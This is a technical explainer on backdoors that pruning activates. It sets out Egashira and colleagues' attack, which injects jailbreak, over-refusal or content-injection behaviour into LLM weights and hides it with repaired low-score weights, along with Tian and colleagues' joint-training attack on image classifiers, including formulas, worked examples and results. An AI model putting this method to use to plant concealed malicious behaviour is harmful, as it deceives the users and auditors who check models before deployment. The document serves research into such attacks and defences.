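The method starts from a table, $X^TX$, that describes the inputs to the layer. Each row of $X$ holds the inputs for one calibration token. The diagonal entries of $X^TX$ are the squared norms that Wanda uses. The other entries measure how far two inputs rise and fall together. SparseGPT adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal, which keeps the next step numerically stable, and inverts the table:

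$$H^{-1} = (X^TX + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Suppose the software removes weight $w_m$ from a row and may change all the others in that row. Frantar and Alistarh use a formula from 1993 for the adjustment that disturbs the row's output least, and for the squared error that remains:

$$\delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

The list $\delta$ gives the change to each weight, including the change that brings $w_m$ itself to zero. The error $\varepsilon_m$ is the pruning score. For a whole layer it reads

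$$S_{ij} = \left[\frac{|W|^2}{\operatorname{diag}\bigl((X^TX+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr)}\right]_{ij}$$

For example, suppose a row has two weights, 1 and 1.2, whose inputs each have a norm of 1 and usually move together, so that the off-diagonal entries of $X^TX$ are 0.9. With $\lambda = 0$, the diagonal entries of the inverse are about 5.26. SparseGPT therefore gives the weight of 1 a score of $1/5.26 = 0.19$, compared with a squared Wanda score of 1. The SparseGPT score is low because the other input carries nearly the same information. When SparseGPT removes this weight, it raises the other one from 1.2 to 2.1, which restores most of the lost output.

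Repeating the exact calculation for every row would take far too long in a large model. Frantar and Alistarh's software instead moves through the columns of the weight table from left to right and adjusts only the weights still to its right. It decides which weights to remove in blocks, usually of 128 columns, and compares scores across all the rows within a block. Removals in the first block change the weights in the second before the software scores them. With this shortcut, the software pruned the 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on a single GPU.

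### When SparseGPT's score becomes Wanda's

Sun and colleagues showed that under two simplifications SparseGPT's score is the square of Wanda's. First set $\lambda$ to zero:

$$S_{ij} = \left[\frac{|W|^2}{\operatorname{diag}\bigl((X^TX)^{-1}\bigr)}\right]_{ij}$$

Then treat $X^TX$ as diagonal, which amounts to assuming that no two inputs tend to rise and fall together. To invert a diagonal table, one inverts each entry separately, so the $j$-th diagonal entry of the inverse is $1/\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$. Dividing by that fraction is the same as multiplying by the squared norm:

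$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|^2 \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2^2 = \bigl(|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2\bigr)^2$$

Squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so Wanda and SparseGPT would rank the weights in a layer identically. They could still remove different weights, because Wanda compares weights within a row and SparseGPT compares them within a block of columns.

Real inputs are correlated, so the match is only approximate, but an adversary can still use Wanda's score as a substitute for SparseGPT's more complicated one. Wanda needs one pass of calibration text through the model and no matrix inversion, and Sun and colleagues report that it can compute its scores 300 times faster than SparseGPT.

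Until SparseGPT begins adjusting weights, all three scores also rank the weights within a column by size, with the smallest scoring lowest. Weights in a column share an input, so they have the same norm and the same entry in the inverse table, and only their size affects their order.

### One row under each method

The table gives each weight's score in an example layer with only one row. The weights are 0.9, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and their inputs have norms of 1, 10, 1 and 3, respectively. The SparseGPT column uses the simplified score and leaves out the later adjustment.

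| Weight | Input norm | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| **Removed at 50% sparsity** | | −0.2 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.1 |

Magnitude pruning removes −0.2, which Wanda ranks as the most important weight in the row. If an adversary expected Wanda and put the repair into both 0.5 and 0.1, magnitude pruning would remove only part of the repair, because it keeps 0.5. Every method removes 0.1, and it is the only weight removed if the user sets the sparsity to 25% instead of 50%.

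This is why an adversary wants to repair the weights with the lowest scores. Egashira and colleagues ranked the base model's weights by Wanda score and repaired the bottom 5% for the jailbreak and over-refusal scenarios and the bottom 1% for content injection. The lowest sparsity they tested was 20%, so a repaired weight could rise somewhat in the ranking and still be pruned.

A weight can have a low Wanda score without being small. A weight of 0.9 whose input has a norm of 0.01 scores only 0.009, but magnitude pruning would very likely keep it. The adversary's choice of weights works for all three pruning methods only if such weights are rare.

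### Why the prediction could fail

The adversary scores the base model's weights to predict which ones will be pruned, but the user prunes the model after injection and repair have changed those weights. Repair directly makes the prediction less accurate. A weight near zero has almost no effect, so it can help cancel the injected behaviour only if training makes it larger, which raises its score and makes it less likely to be pruned. Changes in early layers also alter the inputs to later layers, and therefore the input norms used to score the weights there.

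The user's calibration data will probably differ from the adversary's, which affects the scores of Wanda and SparseGPT but not those of magnitude pruning.

Pruning also changes the scores as it runs. Sun and colleagues' software prunes each layer before scoring the next, so it calculates the norms for later layers after earlier layers have already lost weights. Those norms therefore depend on the sparsity the user chooses, which the adversary doesn't know.

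SparseGPT makes prediction harder because it changes weights within a layer before scoring them. A repaired weight near the right-hand end of a row may receive thousands of small adjustments before it is scored. The adversary can at least know the order, which is fixed from left to right. *ROSE* (Su and Wang, 2026) found that this fixed order gives worse results when the weights form patterns by column, and proposes reordering. A user who pruned with a reordered version would presumably remove a somewhat different set of weights.

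### How well the prediction worked

Egashira and colleagues compared the scores before and after their attack. They computed one set on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, with web pages from C4 as calibration data, and the other on the version altered for content injection, with Wikipedia articles from WikiText. They drew 10,000 weights at random from each layer and plotted each weight's rank in one set against its rank in the other.

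The researchers describe the correlation as strong for Wanda, except among the repaired weights. Those weights' scores had risen noticeably, as expected from the repair training, but most still ranked low enough for pruning to remove them. The researchers tentatively attribute the weaker correlation for SparseGPT to its adjustments. They give no correlation coefficients, and the plot covers one model and one scenario.

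Their count of the repaired weights that pruning removed is more informative because it covers all five main models. The table shows the share removed, averaged over the three scenarios. In every case, the adversary chose the weights by Wanda scores computed on C4, and the user pruned with WikiText where the method needed calibration data.

| Pruning | Gemma-2-9B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
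|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, 20% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 98.3% |
| Wanda, 20% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Wanda, 50% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 91.8% | 93.6% |

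In 23 of these 35 combinations, pruning removed more than 99% of the repaired weights. The results at 20% sparsity are more impressive because pruning would have removed only a fifth of the weights if the adversary had picked them at random, compared with about half at 50% sparsity.

The prediction was least accurate for SparseGPT with 2:4 sparsity, where pruning failed to remove between 6% and 9% of the repaired weights. In two of the scenarios, the adversary repairs 5% of the weights in Llama3.1-8B, so roughly 30 million repaired weights would remain after pruning.

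Errors in the ranking probably matter more under the 2:4 rule. Under unstructured pruning at 50%, a weight survives only if its score rises into the upper half of its comparison group, whereas under 2:4 it survives if at least two of its three neighbours score lower. If high and low scores are scattered at random, a weight at the 5th percentile has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 2:4 pruning, but one that has risen to the 30th percentile has about a 22% chance. SparseGPT's adjustments could move many repaired weights that far without lifting them into the upper half. This would explain why SparseGPT removed at least 99.6% of the repaired weights under unstructured pruning at 50% but far fewer under 2:4, and why the drop is much smaller for Wanda, which makes no adjustments.

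Why OLMo-2-7B differs from the other models is less clear. Even Wanda at 50% sparsity left 1.7% of this model's repaired weights in place, so those weights must have moved from the bottom of their rows' rankings into the upper half.

### What the removal share leaves out

The attack can usually fail even when pruning removes nearly all of the repaired weights. In the jailbreak scenario with Llama3.1-8B at 20% sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT each removed 99.7% of the repaired weights, but the attack success rate after pruning was 93.3% with Wanda and 22.0% with SparseGPT. In the content injection scenario with Gemma-2-9B at 50% sparsity, both methods removed at least 99.9% of the repaired weights, and the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time with Wanda and 9.4% with SparseGPT.

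A likely cause of these gaps is that SparseGPT adjusts the weights it keeps, since failed prediction can't account for them. The adjustments are meant to reproduce each layer's original output, which in a backdoored model includes the effect of the repair. When SparseGPT removes a repaired weight, it may therefore change neighbouring weights to make up for part of the lost effect.

In the two-weight row from earlier, suppose the weight of 1.2 carries the injected behaviour, and the weight of 1 is replaced with a repaired weight of −1 that cancels most of it. Both Wanda and SparseGPT remove the −1. Wanda leaves the 1.2 unchanged, so the injected behaviour returns at full strength. SparseGPT lowers the 1.2 to 0.3, which preserves most of the cancellation.

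The adjustment works this well only if the two inputs are correlated in the calibration data, and it may fail on requests unlike that data. So SparseGPT can weaken the attack but does not reliably stop it, and the choice of calibration data affects the attack's success much more with SparseGPT than with Wanda. Egashira and colleagues had already warned that the adjustments might keep pruning from fully undoing the repair.

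Their results at different sparsities fit this explanation. At 20% sparsity, SparseGPT has more weights left to adjust and less damage to compensate for, so it should preserve the repair better than at 50%. The attack was less successful at 20% in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and scenario. Heavier pruning also makes clean models easier to jailbreak, which could explain part of the difference. It can't explain the difference in content injection, where clean models almost never produced the adversary's chosen word at either sparsity, but the success rate on the backdoored Qwen2.5-7B rose from 24.9% at 20% sparsity to 62.1% at 50%.

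An attack can also succeed when pruning removes a smaller share of the repaired weights. In OLMo-2-7B's jailbreak scenario, SparseGPT at 20% sparsity removed 95.6% of them, one of the lower figures outside 2:4, yet the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. The share counts every repaired weight equally, however much training changed it. The surviving weights might well be the ones that repair changed most, since those had the largest increases in score, but in this model they were not enough to suppress the injected behaviour.

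The share also doesn't cover the injected weights, which have to survive for the behaviour to appear. The adversary injected the behaviour into the half of the weights with the highest Wanda scores. At 20% sparsity nearly all of these should survive, because even the lowest-ranked among them are far above the threshold. At 50% the threshold falls at the edge of the injected set, so small changes in rank will remove some of them. 2:4 sparsity would remove more, even if the adversary predicted every score perfectly, because a group of four may contain three or four injected weights and only two can stay. If high and low scores are scattered at random, this rule removes about 19% of the injected weights.

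## Training a model against its own pruned copy

An adversary has less to predict if they include pruning in the training. In the attack that Tian and colleagues published in 2021, the adversary prunes a copy of the model at every training step and trains both together. The unpruned model learns to label images correctly even when they contain the input trigger, while the pruned copy learns to give the adversary's label whenever the trigger is present.

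### The loss for each model

Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the wanted label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Write $l(f(x), y)$ for the cross-entropy of the unpruned model $f$ on image $x$ when the wanted label is $y$. As before, $x_{\text{tr}}$ is the same image with the trigger, $\hat{f}$ the pruned copy and $t$ the adversary's label. The loss for the unpruned model is

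$$L_{\text{unpruned}} = (1-\beta)\, l(f(x), y) + \beta\, l(f(x_{\text{tr}}), y)$$

Both terms reward the correct label, one on clean images and the other on images with the trigger. The constant $\beta$ sets their relative importance, and Tian and colleagues weighted them equally. The loss for the pruned copy is

$$L_{\text{pruned}} = (1-\gamma)\, l(\hat{f}(x), y) + \gamma\, l(\hat{f}(x_{\text{tr}}), t)$$

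Here $l(\hat{f}(x), y)$ rewards correct labels on clean images, so that the pruned model passes an accuracy check, and $l(\hat{f}(x_{\text{tr}}), t)$ rewards the adversary's label on images with the trigger. The paper gives $\gamma$ as 0.9 in the pruning experiments and states that this favours ordinary accuracy, but a high $\gamma$ favours the backdoor in the printed equation, so the value actually used is uncertain.

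The adversary adds the two losses over all the training images:

$$L = \sum_{(x,y)} \left( L_{\text{unpruned}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{pruned}} \right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the pruned copy counts relative to the unpruned model. Tian and colleagues set it to 1.

For a classifier without a backdoor, $l(\hat{f}(x_{\text{tr}}), t)$ is large, because its pruned copy labels a cat with a white square "cat" and the adversary wants "dog". An ordinary backdoor makes that term small but makes $l(f(x_{\text{tr}}), y)$ large, because the classifier outputs "dog" before pruning too. All four terms can be small only if the model responds to the trigger differently after pruning.

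In a later version of the paper, Tian and colleagues tried training without $L_{\text{unpruned}}$. The pruned copy and the unpruned model share most of their filters, so a backdoor trained into the copy can easily show up in the unpruned model too. A backdoor detector could tell the resulting unpruned models from clean ones.

### How one set of weights serves both models

The pruned copy is not a separate network. It has the same weights as the unpruned model, except that pruning has set some of them to zero. Let $m_i$ be 1 if pruning keeps weight $w_i$ and 0 if pruning removes it. Within one training step, the slope that tells the computer how to change $w_i$ is

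$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{unpruned}}}{\partial w_i} + \alpha\, m_i\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{pruned}}}{\partial \hat{w}_i}$$

where $\hat{w}_i = m_i w_i$ is the weight's value in the pruned copy. For a removed weight, the part that comes from the pruned copy is zero. Training therefore adjusts the removed weights only to improve the unpruned model, but adjusts the kept weights to improve both.

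On an image with the trigger, the two losses pull the kept weights in opposite directions, since one rewards the correct label and the other the adversary's. The weights that pruning removes can resolve this conflict. Suppose the trigger is a white square on a photograph of a cat, and "cat" would lead "dog" by 2 points without it. The square makes the kept filters add 5 points to "dog" and the filters that will be pruned subtract 4. "Dog" gains only 1 point, so the unpruned classifier answers "cat". Pruning takes away the subtraction, so "dog" gains all 5 points and the classifier answers "dog".

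The joint loss thus favours a backdoor in the weights that pruning keeps and a correction in the weights it removes, although the adversary doesn't specify which weights to use for either. Egashira and colleagues instead choose a set of weights for each purpose and train the two sets one after the other.

Making a new copy at every step also keeps the choice of which filters to remove up to date. Tian and colleagues used structured pruning and ranked the filters in each layer by the sum of their weights' absolute values. If training enlarges a filter until it is no longer among the smallest, the next copy keeps it, and the loss reflects the change. Egashira and colleagues instead ranked the weights once, before altering the model.

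### Predicting the sparsity of each layer

The adversary still has to predict how heavily the user's software will prune each layer. An automatic tool might reach an overall sparsity of 30% by removing a tenth of the filters in one layer and half of them in another. The tool that Tian and colleagues chose, part of Microsoft's NNI toolkit, searches for a good combination of per-layer pruning levels by simulated annealing, a method that tries random changes and accepts bad ones less often as the search goes on. It scores each combination by the pruned model's accuracy on sample images.

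One search takes tens of seconds, so repeating it at every training step would be far too slow. Instead, the adversary trains a clean classifier of the same design, runs the tool on it once and records the sparsity of each layer. The adversary keeps these sparsities fixed while training the backdoored model.

The backdoored model has different weights from the clean one, so the tool may prune its layers differently. To check, the adversary runs the tool on the backdoored model. If the layer sparsities have changed too much, the adversary trains another model with the new values and checks again. This process may not converge, but Tian and colleagues found that the first backdoored model was usually close enough, and that a few rounds were enough when it wasn't.

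### Training for an unknown sparsity

If the adversary knows only a likely range for the overall sparsity, each training step uses several copies, pruned by different amounts. The loss for the pruned copy becomes an average over $n$ copies:

$$L_{\text{pruned}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(1-\gamma)\, l(\hat{f}_i(x), y) + \gamma\, l(\hat{f}_i(x_{\text{tr}}), t)\right]$$

Tian and colleagues used three copies, pruned by the smallest amount in the range, the largest amount, and a random amount in between. Each training step then runs every image through a network eight times in total, counting runs with and without the trigger, compared with four for a single copy.

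The adversary also needs a range of sparsities for each layer. To find it, they use the tool to prune a clean model at the lowest and highest overall sparsity, and the layer's sparsities in the two pruned models become the ends of its range. A layer's sparsity can fall as overall sparsity rises. If the tool removes 50% of a layer's filters at the lower overall sparsity but 40% at the higher one, the most lightly pruned copy uses 40% for that layer. That copy can therefore be pruned less than any model the tool would produce.

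Training on a range of sparsities also leaves less room for the backdoor. When the pruned copies remove nested sets of filters, the correction has to sit in filters that even the lightest pruning removes, and the backdoor has to sit in filters that survive the heaviest pruning. Filters between these two groups are of little use for either.

### Imitating a clean model

A model can label images correctly and still differ from a clean model in ways that a detector might pick up. To reduce these differences, Tian and colleagues used a form of distillation, training the unpruned model to reproduce a clean model's output probabilities.

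For example, a clean model might give a photograph of a cat an 85% probability of being a cat, 10% of being a dog and 5% of being something else. An ordinary label would tell the backdoored model only that the answer is "cat". The clean model's probabilities also say how sure it should be, and which mistake would be the most natural. If $f_c$ is the clean model, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{unpruned}} = (1-\beta)\, l(f(x), f_c(x)) + \beta\, l(f(x_{\text{tr}}), f_c(x_{\text{tr}}))$$

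The clean model never learned to react to the trigger, so copying its answers on images with a white square also keeps the backdoor dormant.

The adversary then looks for inputs on which the imitation fails. At each step, the software alters the training images in the direction that makes the two models' outputs differ most, and trains on the altered images as well. The loss for the pruned copy stays the same, because only the unpruned model has to appear clean.

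### Results at 30% sparsity

Tian and colleagues tested the attack on two collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 pictures of objects in ten classes, and GTSRB contains more than 50,000 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They trained three common image classifiers on each collection: VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, which is designed for phones. The trigger was always a white square.

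For each combination of image set and network, they trained five backdoored models with different target labels. They then pruned the models with the automatic tool, giving it 1,000 sample images that they had not used to predict the layer sparsities. The table shows average results for models that imitate a clean one, in the case where the adversary knew the overall sparsity in advance. The attack success rate excludes images that already belong to the target class, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation across the five models.

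| Images and network | Clean model's accuracy | Unpruned, clean images | Unpruned, images with trigger | Pruned, clean images | Attack success rate after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 89.5 ± 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.8% | 93.9% | 93.1% | 91.6% | 96.8 ± 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 92.6% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.0 ± 8.9% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 92.8 ± 6.9% |
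| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 96.4% | 99.4 ± 0.3% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 97.6% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.2 ± 0.2% |

Before pruning, the backdoored models were on average at most 0.5 percentage points less accurate than clean ones, and in three of the six rows they were slightly more accurate. The trigger hardly affected them. On CIFAR-10 it lowered their accuracy by about one point, perhaps only because the square covers part of a very small image.

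Pruning reduced accuracy on clean images by about 4 points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and by at most 2.3 points in the other cases. Tian and colleagues consider this normal for compression. But they compare each pruned model with its own unpruned version, not with a clean model pruned in the same way, so the figures don't show how much of the loss comes from the backdoor. They report similar results at 40% and 50% sparsity.

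The standard deviations in three rows are 7 to 9 points, so some models worked much less well than the average. This matters less to an adversary than to someone who needs every model to work, because an adversary can train several models, prune each one privately and release the best.

Models trained on ordinary labels, without imitation, were slightly less accurate than clean models before pruning, by 1.6 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10. Their attack success rates varied more, from 73.1% to 99.3% when the adversary predicted the layer sparsities only once. The lowest rate was for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It rose to 98.2% when Tian and colleagues repeated the prediction, so the original problem was probably a mismatch in layer sparsities. With imitation, the same network reached 96.8% on the first prediction, perhaps because a model that behaves more like a clean one also gets layer sparsities closer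 to a clean one's.

Imitation made the CIFAR-10 models harder for one detector to recognise, but made the traffic-sign models easier to recognise. An adversary could train a model with and without imitation and test both versions before choosing one.

### Results from 30% to 50% sparsity

In a second experiment, the adversary knew only that the user would choose an overall sparsity between 30% and 50%. The attack succeeded more than 89% of the time across this range for every combination except VGG-16 on traffic signs, where the success rate was only 65% at 30% sparsity. The rate had been 92.8% when the adversary trained the same network for 30% alone, so training for the whole range seems to have weakened the attack, possibly because part of the correction ended up in filters that only heavier pruning removes.

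Training on a range of sparsities was still the better choice for an adversary unsure which sparsity would be used. Models trained only for 30% sparsity worked well at that level, but many quickly became less effective at others. Models trained on the range kept a fairly high attack success rate even somewhat outside it. After light pruning, they were less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than the single-sparsity models, but their accuracy stayed near 90% over a wide range of sparsities.

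Very light pruning can't activate a backdoor at all. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive a lower limit on how much the weights must change before a classifier's answer does. Suppose the correct label's score exceeds the next highest by a margin $M$, and let $K$ be an upper limit on how much the list of scores can change per unit change in the weights. If $\Delta w$ is the list of changes to the weights, a different answer requires

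$$\lVert \Delta w \rVert_2 \geq \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

For pruning, the left-hand side is the square root of the sum of the squared weights removed. This limits the adversary's options, because training the unpruned model to be confident on images with the trigger raises $M$, while the user's software removes the filters with the smallest weights. Passing the limit doesn't guarantee that the backdoor activates, since removing the weights must also push the scores in the right direction.

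### Unfamiliar pruning methods and other limits

Tian and colleagues also pruned the finished models by methods other than the one used in training. Using the tool's only other ranking, which adds up squared weights instead of absolute values, made little difference, and most success rates stayed above 90% across the likely range. This is a mild test because the two rankings are so similar.

In a harder test, Tian and colleagues used FPGM, which removes the filters most easily replaced by others in the same layer, regardless of the size of their weights. Accuracy on clean images became unacceptable before sparsity reached 30%, so they examined lighter pruning that a user might accept. Four of the six range-trained models that imitated a clean one still had success rates above 70%, and two of those exceeded 95%. Random guessing would produce the target label about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10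 and 2.3% on the traffic signs. The backdoor can therefore still work if the adversary guesses the wrong pruning method, but not reliably. Tian and colleagues conclude that the attack is unlikely to succeed if the user's method is rare and unknown to the adversary.

All of these experiments used small image classifiers. The VGG and ResNet models have at most tens of millions of weights, whereas the language models that Egashira and colleagues attacked have at least seven billion. The backdoor also needs an input trigger.

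The user also never retrained the model. Automatic pruning tools were originally designed to fine-tune a network as they prune it, but Tian and colleagues used a version adapted to skip this step. Their results don't show whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning before or after pruning.

### Which attack came first

In the 2021 preprint, Tian and colleagues called their work "the first to use compression to hide a backdoor in a model". In the later version, they claim only to be among the first, and cite two papers from about the same time, by Ma and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, on hiding backdoors that quantization activates. Neither paper covers pruning, so they do not weaken Tian and colleagues' claim to be first for pruning-activated backdoors.

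Four years later, Egashira and colleagues listed "the first pruning-activated attack on LLMs" among their contributions. That claim is consistent with the earlier work, which covered only image classifiers. In their introduction, they go further and say they are the first to investigate whether an adversary can use pruning to covertly trigger malicious behaviour. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Tian and colleagues had already done it. Egashira and colleagues' related-work section covers attacks on language models activated by quantization and fine-tuning, but for image models it mentions pruning only as a defence against backdoors.

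The later attack is still new in that it works on much larger models, needs no input trigger, and accounts for users choosing any of three methods for removing individual weights.

In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor for 2:4 sparsity and compared it with Tian and colleagues' 2021 attack. Evans and Tanner credit Tian and colleagues and Hong and colleagues with showing that pruning or quantization can activate hidden behaviour. Evans and Tanner extend this work to low-rank compression, which replaces a table of weights with an approximation that takes fewer numbers to store.

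## Injecting into kept weights and repairing with removed ones

In a paper that appeared in October 2025 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Egashira and colleagues choose beforehand which weights will carry the malicious behaviour and which will hide it. They therefore train only the unpruned model and don't need the pruned copy that Tian and colleagues train.

### The three steps

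The adversary first runs web text through the base model and computes a Wanda score for every weight. The 50% of weights with the highest scores will carry the malicious behaviour, and the lowest 5% (1% in the content-injection scenario) will hide it. The weights in between, almost half of the model, never change.

The adversary then injects the malicious behaviour by fine-tuning the model on examples of it, changing only the top half of the weights and freezing the rest. The resulting model shows this behaviour even before pruning.

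Repair fine-tunes the injected model on examples of good behaviour, and only the lowest-scoring weights may change. Because the adversary freezes the injected weights, repair can't erase the changes made by injection and can only counteract them. In the jailbreak scenario, both steps make one pass through the same 4,900 harmful questions, paired with compliant answers for injection and refusals for repair.

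The adversary doesn't need to know the user's exact sparsity, because any cutoff among the unchanged weights in the middle removes the repaired weights and keeps the injected ones.

### The two training objectives

Write $M_0$ for the base model and $M_\theta$ for the model with its current weights $\theta$. During injection, the adversary changes only the top-scoring weights, $\theta_{\text{inj}}$, to reduce

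$$L_{\text{inj}} = \text{CE}(M_\theta; D_{\text{inj}}) + \mu\, \text{KL}(M_0 \,\Vert\, M_\theta; D_{\text{reg}})$$

During repair, the adversary changes only the lowest-scoring weights, $\theta_{\text{rep}}$, to reduce

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \text{CE}(M_\theta; D_{\text{rep}}) + \mu\, \text{KL}(M_0 \,\Vert\, M_\theta; D_{\text{reg}})$$

Here $D_{\text{inj}}$ contains examples of the malicious behaviour, $D_{\text{rep}}$ contains examples of good behaviour, and $D_{\text{reg}}$ contains an equal number of ordinary instructions. CE is the cross-entropy from the previous section, which is small when the model gives a high probability to each successive token of the example answer.

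The other term keeps the model's general behaviour close to that of the base model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If the base model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the altered model gives it $q(v)$, the divergence at that point in the answer is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

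The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. Suppose the base model assigns 80% to "yes" and 20% to "no". An altered model that assigns them 60% and 40% has a divergence of about 0.09, and one that assigns them 8% and 92% has a divergence of about 1.54. The penalty grows steeply when the altered model assigns a very low probability to a token that is likely under the base model.

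Egashira and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.01, so even the larger divergence would add only about 0.015 to the loss. By comparison, a token to which the model gives a probability of 1% has a cross-entropy of 4.6. The KL term therefore constrains the model only weakly, and it may not be the only reason the model keeps its abilities. Training briefly and freezing a large share of the weights should also limit how far the model drifts.

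In the over-refusal and content-injection scenarios, the KL term works against injection. The model should learn to refuse ordinary questions in the first and to mention a particular brand when answering them in the second, but the KL term penalises both changes on the ordinary instructions in $D_{\text{reg}}$. With a small $\mu$, the malicious examples outweigh this penalty. The jailbreak scenario has less of this conflict because its malicious behaviour concerns a separate set of harmful questions. During repair, both terms push the model towards normal answers.

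Repair can leave the unpruned model behaving differently from the base model. In the jailbreak scenario, it trains the model to refuse harmful questions, including questions that the base model might have answered. This could explain why the unpruned Llama3.1-8B complied with 2.0% of harmful test requests after the attack, compared with 7.3% for the base model.

### An example neuron

The following example uses made-up numbers. A neuron has six inputs, all equal to 1, and the malicious behaviour appears when its output exceeds 2.0. Since the inputs are equal, Wanda ranks the weights by size, and pruning at 50% sparsity removes the three smallest.

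| Stage | Weights | Output, unpruned | Output, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0, −1.0, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| After injection | 2.3, −1.0, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.25 | 2.10 |
| After repair | 2.3, −1.0, 0.8, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 1.95 | 2.10 |

Injection raises the largest weight by 0.3, which takes the output above 2.0. Repair changes the three weights of 0.05 to −0.05, which lowers the output by 0.3, back to the base model's value. When the user prunes the neuron, she removes these three negative weights, and the output rises to 2.10.

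Injection must add more than it takes to make the unpruned neuron misbehave. The base model's three large weights give 1.80 on their own, so injection must add more than 0.20 for the behaviour to appear after pruning. If it added only 0.15, the unpruned neuron would output 2.10 after injection and misbehave, but the finished neuron would output 1.95 after pruning and the attack would fail. An adversary who never tests a pruned copy during training runs this risk, but can still prune the finished model before releasing it and start again if the backdoor does not activate.

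If pruning removes every repaired weight and leaves the others unchanged, the pruned model's output is the same as it would have been without the repair. Experiments on real models support the idea that the repaired weights hide the malicious behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues put those weights back into pruned models, most of the behaviour disappeared.

### How much one repaired weight can cancel

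An adversary could try to repair the neuron with a single weight by changing one 0.05 to −0.25, which would again give an unpruned output of 1.95. The attack would still work at 50% sparsity, because −0.25 is among the three smallest weights in magnitude. But if the user removes only two of the six weights, the two remaining 0.05s go and the −0.25 stays, so the output is 1.85 and the malicious behaviour doesn't appear. With the repair spread over three weights, removing any two of them gives 2.05, and the backdoor activates.

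The general limit comes from the pruning cutoff. Call the cutoff $\tau$ and suppose, as before, that all inputs are 1. A weight $w$ that starts below the cutoff must also end below it, so training can change it by less than $|w| + \tau$, which is itself less than $2\tau$. To cancel an injected amount $C$, the adversary therefore needs

$$k > \frac{C}{2\tau}$$

repaired weights. Suppose magnitude pruning has a cutoff of 0.06 in the layer that contains the example neuron. Each 0.05 can then fall to just above −0.06, a change of almost 0.11. Hiding the behaviour requires a reduction of at least 0.25, from 2.25 to 2.00. Two weights can't supply that much, but three can. The same arithmetic applies to a real layer, where weights of every size lie close together and a repaired weight that grows soon overtakes others.

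Choosing weights with larger inputs doesn't get around the limit under Wanda. Over $T$ calibration tokens, the typical contribution of a weight to the output, measured as a root mean square, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (W_{ij} X_{tj})^2} = \frac{|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2}{\sqrt{T}} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $X_{tj}$ is input $j$ at token $t$. A larger input makes the weight more effective but raises its score by the same factor. The exception is an input that is small on the calibration text and large on the requests the adversary cares about. A weight attached to that input could score low and still do a good deal of the hiding. Such inputs may well exist in the jailbreak scenario, since ordinary web pages contain few harmful requests.

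Evans and Tanner derived the smallest weight change in one layer that produces a given change in output. For a single neuron with inputs $x$, lowering the output by $C$ requires the change

$$\Delta w = -\frac{C\,x}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

which spreads the work over all the inputs in proportion to their size. With $k$ inputs of 1, each weight falls by $C/k$. In the example, $C$ is 0.3 and $k$ is 3, so each repaired weight falls by 0.1, as in the table. Their bound from the previous section, which grows with the model's margin, applies to repair as well: an adversary who makes the injected behaviour too strong gives repair more to cancel.

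The example neuron is easier to repair than a real one because its inputs are always 1. If another request doubled the input to the largest weight and left the rest unchanged, injection would add 0.6 to the output, but repair would still subtract only 0.3. For the two changes to cancel on many different requests, the inputs to the repaired weights, or some combination of those inputs, must rise and fall roughly together with the inputs to the injected weights. Repairing more weights makes more combinations possible.

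### Choosing the size of the repair set

A large repair set can cancel more of the injected behaviour, but a small one can stay further from the pruning cutoff. Egashira and colleagues chose small sets to make repair "far more brittle" than injection. Pruning should then destroy the repair while the injected behaviour survives.

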